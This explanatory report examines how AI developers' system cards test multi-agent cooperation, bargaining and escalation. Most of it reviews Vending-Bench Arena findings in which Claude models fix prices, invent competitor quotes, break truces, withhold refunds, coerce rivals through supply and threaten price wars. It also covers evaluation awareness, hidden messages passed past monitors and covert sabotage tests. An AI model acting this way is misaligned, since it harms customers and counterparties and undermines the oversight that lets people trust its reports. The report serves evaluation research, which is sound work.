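# Do frontier AI developers' model reports measure cooperation, bargaining and escalation between agents?

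## What counts as measuring cooperation or escalation

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When they release a model, they usually publish a technical report on the tests they ran beforehand. Many of those tests involve one model and a single task or user. But developers now also sell their models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or an email account. Agents acting for different firms will eventually meet, and they may have to bargain, share a resource, keep a promise or settle a dispute. Whether developers measure how their models behave in these situations depends a good deal on what counts as a measurement.

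### Model reports and the documents around them

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses "model report" for a developer's public documentation of its safety tests on a newly deployed model, and treats "model card" and "system card" as synonyms. Because the search here goes beyond safety tests, "model report" in this report means any document that a developer publishes about a model's tests at or near release, mainly system cards and model cards.

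Developers write their own model reports, usually in a hurry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, describes in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure because the report has to accompany a commercial launch. The reports can still be long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

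Cards also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the model launched, but its change log runs to 29 September and includes corrected scores on a health benchmark and new appendices on other products. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later. The corrections included the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small vending business.

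Three other documents are easy to confuse with a card. In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a risk report, a developer uses the test evidence to judge the overall danger. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model causes catastrophe by acting in unintended ways from very low to low, and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to that report for the same judgement. A launch post announces the model to customers and summarizes the tests. OpenAI's short safety overview also summarizes them and directs readers to the full Astra card. Anthropic (2026) uses the heading "Model Report" for the summaries on its Transparency Hub, but adds that it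 ran further evaluations and that the complete published results are in the system card.

### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard vocabulary for failures between AI agents. The report, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, sorts these failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether we want them to cooperate.

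Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act in ways that fit together. To show it, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training.

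Conflict can arise only where goals differ. Most dealings between people, firms or states are mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Hammond and colleagues define conflict in these settings as any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for anyone else. This covers wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. An agent may serve its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) perfectly and still end up in a ruinous fight with an equally loyal agent on the other side.

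Collusion is cooperation that we do not want because it harms a third party, such as customers, or the agents' own principals.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, whereas conflict and collusion stem from the agents' incentives and may get worse as models become more capable. Any stronger model should therefore score higher on teamwork, and a higher score is weak evidence about conflict or collusion.

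### Two sellers, or two countries on a lake

In a mixed-motive example, two sellers, A and B, offer the same product, and each seller either holds a high price or cuts it each week. Each cell gives A's weekly earnings, then B's.

| | B holds | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| **A cuts** | 14, 3 | 6, 6 |

In a single week, if B holds, A earns 14 by cutting and 10 by holding. If B cuts, A earns 6 by cutting and 3 by holding. A earns more by cutting whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both cut and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had held. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

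Repeating the game can make holding the price more profitable than cutting it. Suppose each seller holds until the other cuts, then cuts every week after that, and each week has a probability *p* of being followed by another. Holding throughout earns an expected 10/(1 − *p*). Cutting now earns 14 once and 6 a week afterwards, for an expected total of 14 + 6*p*/(1 − *p*). Holding earns more when *p* is greater than one half, so two agents in a long simulation can keep the price up without discussing it.

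The same numbers could describe two countries, A and B, that discharge waste into the same lake. To hold is to respect an agreed limit, and to cut is to cheat on it. Agents that hold year after year are keeping a treaty that everybody around the lake has reason to want. In the market, the table leaves out the customers. If the lower price is worth 12 a week to them, the sellers together gain 8 by holding (20 against 12) and the customers lose 12. Hammond and colleagues would call the collapse of the treaty a conflict, and the survival of the high price collusion.

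An agent that cooperates in nine rounds out of ten has a "cooperation rate" of 90% in both stories. Nobody can tell from that figure whether the agent behaved well without knowing who else the outcome affects. There is real-world evidence for the market version. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which adopting price-setting algorithms raised margins by 28% where two stations competed.

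Earnings are also a poor guide to conduct. A seller averages 10 if both it and its rival hold their prices every week. It also averages 10 if it undercuts a trusting rival in half the weeks, earning 14, and fights a price war in the other half, earning 6.

### Five kinds of measure

A model report may contain any of five kinds of test under a heading such as "multi-agent", and they answer different questions.

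In a team-performance measure, testers give several agents one shared goal. Commonly, one model splits up a job and hands the parts to copies of itself or to smaller models. The testers score the share of jobs the team completes, its cost or speed and, in a careful design, its gain over a single agent with the same budget. A good score shows that dividing the work helps and that miscoordination is rare. It cannot show whether an agent keeps its word to a party with other interests, because no agent in the team can gain by breaking it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. Team tests belong to the first case, and the study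 places failures from misaligned incentives in the other two.

Bargaining measures give agents something to divide. Testers might give a buyer's agent a budget and a seller's agent a lowest acceptable price, and keep each limit private, or they might have an agent run a business for a simulated year among suppliers and competitors. They score the price, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, or the money in the account at the end. These scores measure skill at getting good terms, but somebody has to read the transcripts to find out whether the agent got them by lying about a rival offer. A failed deal doesn't always mean that an agent bargained badly. Hammond and colleagues cite a classic result in economics, by Myerson and Satterthwaite, that when buyer and seller each know only their own valuation of a good, nothing can guarantee that every worthwhile trade goes through.

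To measure conduct towards agents with different goals, the tester needs a mixed-motive setting and a real temptation, like the 14 in the table above. A cooperation measure then records how often agents reach an agreement that leaves all sides better off, how often they keep it, and what they do after another side breaks it. GovSim, a benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, gives groups of language models a lake to fish, a pasture to graze or a pollution limit to observe, and counts the runs in which the shared resource survives. Piatti and colleagues, who built it, tested 15 models in 2024, and the best kept the resource alive in only 54% of runs. That score is easy to interpret because the agents have no customers to cheat. In a market, the test must also record how the agreement affects people outside it.

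Some developers instead test for contact between agents that are supposed to work separately. They give the agents separate tasks and some channel, open or improvised, for reaching each other, then count messages, hidden signals or joint rule-breaking. Every instance is a fault, however well the agents work together. A high count shows that isolation failed, but a low count could mean either that the agents stayed separate or that they hid their contact well. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, also included in Hammond and colleagues' survey, researchers told one model to hide a message in ordinary text for another model to decode while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time.

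The remaining kind is crisis escalation. The tester sets up a dispute and gives the agent a set of possible replies, ranging from talks and concessions through threats to retaliation or force. The score may be the share of runs in which the agent chose force when milder replies were available, or a weighted sum of all its actions. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models played eight simulated states. All five models escalated in some form, even from neutral starting positions. Such a score shows a leaning within one scenario, and it depends on the replies available, the weight the tester gave each one, and whether the model had any reason to treat the crisis as more than a game. Escalation can also occur in non-military disputes, such as when a supplier's agent responds to a late payment by threatening to publish private data.

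Single-agent safety scores cannot replace these tests. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and treat multi-agent risks as a separate category, with dynamics that cannot be predicted by testing agents one at a time. They also ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and found almost no agreement on which models were safest, which is a reason not to rely on any one test. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). None of the four was a multi-agent test, so the finding is at best suggestive for cooperation. Small changes in a test's format can also affect scores. On a virology test with one right answer per question, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues note that when the models were asked for every correct answer, o3 scored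 44% and o1 35%.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do when it tries, while a propensity is something it tends to do without being pushed. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to consider propensities as well as capabilities when they search for sources of risk. The law firm BCLP lists offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight among the code's examples of capabilities, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias among its examples of propensities.

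A single score often mixes propensity with capability. Anthropic tests whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful side task during an ordinary job while an automated monitor watches. On one such test, with its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic says the figure is low because Haiku often declined to try and the monitor caught most of its attempts. The refusals reflect propensity, but getting caught reflects limited capability, and the next model may be more capable.

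Cooperation tests have the same ambiguity. In the hidden-message experiment, the researchers told the models to conceal messages, so it measured capability, not how often models would do this unasked. A model that never forms a cartel in a simulation may be unwilling, or may not have noticed that a cartel would be profitable. Most questions about conflict between agents are about propensity, which testers have to measure in situations where the model has the skill and a motive and nobody has told it what to do.

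Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, makes propensity even harder to measure. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the Astra card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The company also renamed one of its measures "verbalized metagaming" to make clear that it counts only cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it.

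In most safety tests, the worry is that a model behaves better because it suspects it is being watched. In games and simulated markets, that suspicion could bias results in either direction. A model that recognises a Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate because that is the familiar textbook answer. A model that believes a market is simulated may fix prices freely because it thinks there are no real customers. Neither result would reliably predict how the model would behave when running a real shop.

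### Rules for reading a report

The main source is the latest version of the full system card or model card, including its appendices and change log. A risk report on the same model also counts if it was published at or near release. One example is the Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, which Anthropic links to from that model's card. A safety framework does not count, because it describes intended tests. A result that appears only in a launch post or summary counts, but the absence of a result there is not evidence that the developer didn't measure it, because these texts are condensed.

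Searching a report for word stems finds more than searching for whole words. The useful search terms are multi-agent, subagent, orchestrat-, other agents, cooperat-, negotiat-, bargain-, pric-, cartel, collu-, agreement, threat, retaliat- and escalat-, and the names of known tests such as Vending-Bench. Every hit needs reading in context, because "agent" also matches nerve agents, "escalat-" matches privilege escalation (an intruder gaining extra access rights), and "cooperat-" matches models that decline to cooperate with a criminal. A search can miss charts that a developer saved as images, so section headings also need checking by eye.

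Three labels cover the outcomes. "Reported" means that the developer describes a test and gives a result, as a number or in words. "Mentioned" means that the developer names the subject, perhaps as a gap or a plan, but gives no result. "Not found" means that a search of one dated version found neither a result nor a mention. Reed and colleagues used a similar scale, grading reports as satisfying, partly satisfying or not satisfying each criterion on a list. Their written rubric still required subjective judgement, so in most cases two analysts graded separately before all three authors met to settle differences. They then invited the companies to object. A "reported" label does not mean that the test was good. McCaslin and colleagues likewise stress that their standard grades how well developers report a test, not how good the test is.

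"Not found" never means "not tested", because a developer may run a test and leave it out of its report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for a common reporting format, starts from the complaint that readers cannot reliably identify what a report omits. Developers leave out details that could help an attacker, share some results privately with government institutes, and run out of time before a launch. Some may also disclose selectively, which McCaslin and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of such reports. Only a developer's own statement that it ran no such test would justify writing "not tested".

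## Price-fixing and broken agreements in Anthropic's market simulation

Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards report how Claude models did in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business built by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models. The score is the model's bank balance, but Andon Labs also reads the transcripts, and in 2026 it found Claude models fixing prices with competitors, inventing rival offers and breaking agreements. Anthropic included some of these findings in its cards and has offered two explanations, one about the instructions the models received and one about their training.

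### A year with a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson designed the original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), to find out whether a language model can stay coherent over a long job. Every step in running a vending machine is simple, yet they observed that performance often deteriorated as a run went on. Their simulation had one machine and no competitors.

Anthropic's cards use a later version, Vending-Bench 2. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, sets prices, deals with customers and pays a daily fee. Each action, even answering a complaint, takes up simulated time. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, the second version added suppliers who work against the agent, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in the account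 at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. That is a small number of runs, but each is long. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, puts a single run at 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 quotes two phrases from the agent's instructions: "will be judged solely on your bank account balance" and "do what it takes to maximize profits".

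Vending-Bench 2 measures bargaining, since much of the profit depends on the terms the agent gets from suppliers. The balance alone doesn't show how the agent got those terms.

### Rivals at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark of the same family, surveys other simulated shops, most of which have a single store. Arena's agents can email one another, trade stock and send money. They can also report a competitor to the management for unfair behaviour. TechFeed reports that the agents know they are dealing with other AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. Andon Labs notes in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that customers almost always choose the cheapest product.

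The Arena has its own prompt. Online notes on one of Anthropic's cards quote part of it under the heading *Andon Labs*. The prompt tells the agents they are competing with one another, and its sentence about what happens after a year begins "only the most profitable agents". The notes describe this as a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

In July 2026, agents in this setting were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol at once cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Suppose three machines share 90 sales a day. At $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. A machine that charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15 can sell all 90 and earn $57.60. The incentive to cheat is the same as in the two-seller game, but the reward is much larger because undercutting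 by one cent wins nearly every customer.

The price floor would have cost customers money, so breaking it helped them slightly. An Arena transcript can therefore contain two separate faults, a conspiracy against customers and a false promise to a fellow conspirator. Counting broken agreements captures only the false promises, while counting cartels (agreements among competitors to keep prices up) misses them and treats a cartel that collapsed within a day the same as one that lasted all year.

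### Opus 4.6: a balance on page 29, a cartel on page 120

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) covers the simulation in two places. A short entry in the capabilities chapter, on page 29, gives a final balance of $8,017.59, compared with the previous record of $5,478.20, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Futurism reports that the Opus 4.6 balance is an average of five runs. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' own post, gives the same number but in one place calls it profit, although it includes the agent's starting $500. Anthropic's entry lists negotiating with suppliers among the skills the test demands but does not mention competitors.

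The alignment assessment does mention competitors, on page 120, in a section on external testing by Andon Labs. Andon Labs told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was highly motivated to win and took concerning actions more often than earlier models. According to Anthropic's summary, the model fixed prices with competitors, misled them, exploited one that was desperate, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. Anthropic reports the balance to the cent but describes the conduct only through a few anecdotes, with no count or rate.

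Anthropic includes quotations for two of the anecdotes. In one, Opus 4.6 told a competitor that it was "aligning" with a second competitor on $2.50 for soda and snacks and $3.00 for water, and asked the first to charge about the same. In the other, it had promised a customer called Bonnie a $3.50 refund but hadn't sent it. Its written reasoning then moved between pretending to have paid, ignoring her, and paying because handling more of her emails would take time worth more than the refund. Anthropic adds in a footnote that the model was right about the value of time.

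The list of misconduct combines behavior from two tests. The single-agent simulation has no other players, so the collusion must come from the Arena, which Opus 4.6 also entered, according to Futurism. Anthropic names only Vending-Bench 2 in the passage, so a reader who saw only the description on page 29 would have trouble working out who the "other players" were.

Anthropic points to the phrases in the prompt as unusually direct invitations to single-minded optimisation, but it is not certain what role they played. It advises developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when a prompt tells the model to maximise one narrow measure of success. This advice implies that earlier models were safer under similar wording, and so that the prompt is only part of the explanation. Anthropic had only brief access to the transcripts and could use them solely to diagnose the new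 behaviour. It does not expect such prompts to make much difference to more extreme deliberate misuse.

Anthropic mentions none of this in the card's abstract, where it gives concealment of sabotage and overly agentic behaviour in computer use as examples of areas where misaligned behaviour had increased.

### Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic published cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Andon Labs reports that both, like Opus 4.6, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. An agent can dictate prices this way by selling stock to a rival that lacks a cheap supplier, then making further deliveries depend on what the rival charges. This is close to coercion, but it appears in the score only as a larger balance. Andon Labs ran the Arena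 on Mythos Preview as part of the external testing for Anthropic's card, according to the *Andon Labs* notes.

In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave a cause for Opus 4.7's conduct. It had found that training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and it removed that training for Opus 4.8. If that is right, training a model not to be cheated by other agents may also have made it more willing to cheat them. Anthropic gives no figures for the effect in that passage, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the dishonesty came from the training and how much was already present in Opus 4.6.

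The balances changed greatly between these models. The figures below come from the cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

### Opus 4.8: a clean report and a 34% price rise

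Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) again puts the score in the capabilities chapter and the conduct in the alignment assessment. Andon Labs reviewed the model's behaviour and, in Anthropic's words, "did not find clear instances" of the kind of concerning conduct discussed in other recent cards. Anthropic attributes this to removing the business training, but reports that the removal also made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to scammers and less able to negotiate good deals with other agents. Anthropic was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty.

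Andon Labs published its own account the same day, and it does not quite match Anthropic's. Andon Labs agreed that the deception and power-seeking had gone, but reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and in agreements to divide up the market. In one run, the model considered whether it might get into trouble for collusion, noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors, then sent its agreement and raised its core drinks prices by about 34%. A few steps later it wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

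Price collusion was the first item in Anthropic's list of concerns about Opus 4.6, so it is unclear why it does not count as an instance here. Anthropic may have had mainly the lies and power-seeking in mind, or may have thought the cartels were not clear enough cases. Either way, a reader relying on this passage would conclude that the market misconduct had stopped, but according to Andon Labs, one kind had only become rarer.

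Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they did not keep to the fixed price. In one message, it told a competitor to restore its benchmark prices, saying that Opus 4.8 and a partner had "far deeper reserves" and that the competitor would run out of money first. Such threats sustain high prices in the repeated two-seller game, so the model was using the standard method of enforcing a cartel. An escalation measure would also pick up the message, but the balance does not reflect it.

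The fall in the balance is harder to interpret than Anthropic's explanation suggests. Andon Labs confirms the loss of bargaining skill. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". But Opus 4.8 did much better at High effort than at Max, which Andon Labs suspects is due to a memory problem. At Max it produced about five times as many reasoning tokens, filled its context window sooner, and had to compress its history more than twice as often. Part of the lost money may therefore be unrelated to honesty.

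### Fable 5 and the nine cartels

Twelve days later, on 9 June, Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5. The card includes a Vending-Bench result whose effort setting Anthropic soon had to correct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted the same day, describes how the model behaved and calls it a partial step back from Opus 4.8.

Some of the old tactics had returned. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices, and wrote that it saw a chance to lock him into a relationship "where I control the supply chain".

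In the Arena, Fable 5 faced Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in five runs and was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Unlike the anecdotes in the Opus 4.6 card, these results give rates of misconduct, but they do not come from Vending-Bench itself.

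The gap between nine and four is suggestive, but if both models formed cartels at the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts). Andon Labs is cautious about the five Arena runs for the same reason. It also considers a simpler explanation, that Fable 5 had more contact with its rivals, since it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Allowing for volume narrows the gap, but Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

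Fable 5's reasoning struck Andon Labs most. In one run the model ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but elsewhere in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs interprets this to mean that models take up bad behaviour when training rewards it, then look for ways to avoid seeing themselves as bad. It also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to bring it about. It speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily somebody could detect an act rather than how much harm the act does. A less sinister possible explanation is that price talk among competitors can be hard to tell apart from ordinary business talk, whereas fraud is hard to describe as anything else.

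Despite colluding on prices, Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. A seller outside a cartel can win customers driven away by the members' high prices. This may have helped GPT-5.5, though Andon Labs does not make that argument.

### Opus 5: eleven broken truces

The contents list of Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has no entry for Vending-Bench. The card could still mention the test elsewhere, so a search of the full text would give stronger evidence of its absence. Timing may have played a part, since TechFeed dates the Arena round with Opus 5 to 24 July and an Anthropic announcement about the model to 25 July. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, however, Andon Labs had results ready on the day the card came out.

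Andon Labs still published its Opus 5 results, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports the main findings. Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, and it broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements by proposing to divide up products or set price floors. Over six Arena runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds.

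Eleven is a raw count of broken truces, and TechRepublic doesn't give the total number of truces each model made. A model that makes thirty truces and breaks eleven is more reliable than one that makes two and breaks both. The count is still evidence about good faith, because a model that repeatedly proposes agreements and then breaks them is exploiting the trust of whoever signs. It is a poor measure of harm to customers, who benefit when a price truce fails.

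Press reports also mixed up the two tests. On the single-agent version, Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 over five runs and ranked first on the leaderboard. In the Arena it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Those are TechFeed's figures. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports the $11,182 as if Opus 5 had earned it competing against the other two models.

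Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and TechFeed presents the Arena results as a direct challenge to that claim. The claim and the results can both be true, because a model could deceive rarely on average across many kinds of scenario but often in the one kind where deception makes money.

### How much the simulation can tell

*AutoVend* argues that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, and the Arena results support this. Fable 5 colluded and finished last, GPT-5.5 refused to collude and finished ahead of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol double-crossed its partners and finished first. Ranking the three by money does not reflect how they behaved.

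Good conduct is also ambiguous, because it may come from a lack of skill. Andon Labs compares Opus 4.8's business failures with those of much weaker models, and a model that cannot tell a scam from a real wholesaler may also miss some chances to cheat. Anthropic plans to restore the business skills without the dishonesty, which would help to separate lack of skill from a propensity for honesty. If a later model bargains as well as Opus 4.7 and still tells suppliers the truth, its honesty reflects a propensity.

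Results also depend on the other models in the simulation, because a cartel needs a willing partner. The partners changed between rounds, so cartel counts from June and July are not comparable. In the June round, Opus 4.8 joined a cartel when Fable 5 asked. Its card also describes a loosely similar case. In an automated audit, outside reviewers found only one clear instance of seriously concerning behaviour related to compromising AI safety measures, and in that instance Opus 4.8 was following another AI system's instructions. Two observations do not establish a pattern, but a test with a single agent would miss any tendency to go along with other AI systems.

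The most obvious objection to all of these findings is that the agents were told to do whatever it takes. An agent that fixes prices under such an order is arguably obeying its principal, and the Arena's threat to weak performers adds to the pressure. But some real principals will give orders like these, and price-fixing is illegal whoever orders it. The prompt also can't explain why models differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude in the simulation, saying that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 stopped lying to suppliers after a change in training. The prompt probably brings out tendencies that come from training, which would make Anthropic's two explanations compatible. Repeating the runs with a milder instruction, such as to make a good profit within the law, would show how much the wording contributes.

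The models also suspected that the market was not real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes treated collusion as a permitted move in a game, and sometimes held back because the simulation might contain a programmed punishment. Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8's restraint came from fear of consequences, whereas older models had given ethical reasons. If so, the restraint might disappear in a market where the model expects nobody to be checking. Similar suspicion is common in other tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell real usage data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

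Andon Labs and Anthropic have also had an AI manage a real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic describes it as a logical next step after the simulation, to see how the results carry over to the physical world. Misconduct there could hurt real customers, but the shop's single AI manager has no AI competitors to collude with.

Anthropic can test the effect of suspicion more directly. In the cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, it reports experiments in which researchers suppress the model's internal representations of being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. For Opus 4.8 the changes were modest. The experiments in the Opus 4.6 card include behavioural audits, tests of deception and flattery, and questions about biology, but not the market simulation. Running the Arena this way would show whether the cartels depend on the model's belief that its customers are imaginary.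 Andon Labs could not do this alone, because the method requires access to the model's internals.

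## Claude Opus 5: team results reported, conduct between agents acknowledged as a gap

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. Its "Multi-Agent" section, on page 163, is about copies of Opus 5 working together on one task. The alignment assessment, which starts on page 78 and covers how the model behaves, contains very little about other agents. Another Claude model, which Anthropic had asked to check a draft, pointed this out. Anthropic broadly agreed and said it planned to add the missing analysis in future. Andon Labs also watched Opus 5 deal with rivals in a market.

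### Five or ten copies on one task

Anthropic tried two arrangements. In the first, five or ten copies of Opus 5 work on the task at the same time. Every copy has the same tools and reads the full task, and a lead copy coordinates the others and submits the answer. Copies use the Send Message tool to message one or more teammates, who see the message after their next tool result. The Wait for Message tool pauses a copy until a message arrives. On coding tasks, each copy edits its own version of the code and shares changes through Git, the standard system for merging programmers' work.

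The second arrangement, asynchronous subagents, starts with a single lead agent that can create any number of helpers and keep working while they run. Each helper sees only the lead's instructions, not the original task, and can message the lead and the other helpers. After reporting back, a helper stays idle until the lead gives it a new task or deletes it.

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find hard-to-locate information on the open web. The ten-agent team answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, 3.1 points above the best single agent. The subagents scored 2.8 points above a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast as that single agent and a team of ten 5.9 times, so doubling the team added little speed. Perhaps the additional copies searched the same pages, or one slow copy holds up a team of any size. Anthropic doesn't report counts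 of messages or repeated searches that would show which.

In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, leaving 166. A team of five reached an average pass rate of 60% on the hidden tests 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. Subagents gave a smaller speedup but the highest final score. On both benchmarks, the faster arrangements used more tokens and so cost more.

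Anthropic ran all of this on a pre-release configuration, without the classifiers that normally screen requests, and advises readers to compare the arrangements with one another and ignore the absolute scores. The speed figures also need care. Anthropic estimates each agent's time by dividing its tokens by fixed processing rates and adding the time its tools took, then uses the slowest agent's total as the team's time. This removes the effect of busy servers, but the method as described in July doesn't count the time an agent spends waiting for a teammate. If one agent works for ten minutes and a second waits for its message before working for ten more, the team needs twenty minutes but the formula gives ten.

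In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added a rule for idle time. When two agents interact, the one whose clock is behind moves it forward to match the other's. With this rule, a team of five copies of Fable 5.1 was still about twice as fast as one copy on ProgramBench. This is only a rough check because the models differ, but it suggests that the July figure for ProgramBench was roughly right. There is no such check for BrowseComp, where the claimed speed-ups were much larger.

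### One goal, no temptation

These team results don't measure bargaining or conflict. Suppose the rivals in the two-seller game were copies working for one owner, who cares only about the total. The total is 20 if both hold, 17 if one cuts, and 12 if both cut. Holding is now the better choice whatever the other copy does (20 against 17, or 17 against 12), so any model that can compare the totals will hold, whether or not it would cooperate with a rival.

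Anthropic grades one result for the whole team of Opus 5 copies, so a copy that hoarded a finding or misled a teammate would gain nothing. A completely ruthless model would score just as well if it aimed for the right answer. The team also has no outsiders to exploit and no private limits to protect, and no member can walk away.

A team score is also a poor measure of how well the agents communicate. A helper may send the lead an unchecked claim without affecting the score, if the claim happens to be true or the lead discards it.

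Anthropic could use the same messaging tools for a harder test. Testers could give five copies separate tasks, grade each copy only on its own task, and have all five share one token allowance. A copy that took more than a fifth of the tokens would help its own score and hurt the others', and the messages would show whether the copies agreed on a division and kept to it. This would measure cooperation, though not with agents from other developers.

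### Team scores since Opus 4.5

Anthropic reported this kind of result at least as early as the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) cites pages 22 to 24, which report a search benchmark where Opus 4.5 acted as orchestrator, assigning work to the smaller Haiku and Sonnet models or to other copies of Opus. The blogger had long suspected that orchestration would help for much the same reason as human teamwork, because members' different strengths make up for one another's weaknesses, and took these pages as some evidence for this. That explanation fits the Opus 5 teams less well, because every member is the same model. Their advantage comes from working in parallel and using more tokens.

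BrowseComp scores for teams appear in later cards too.

| Model | Best single agent | Best team | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 83.73% | 86.57% | 2.8 |
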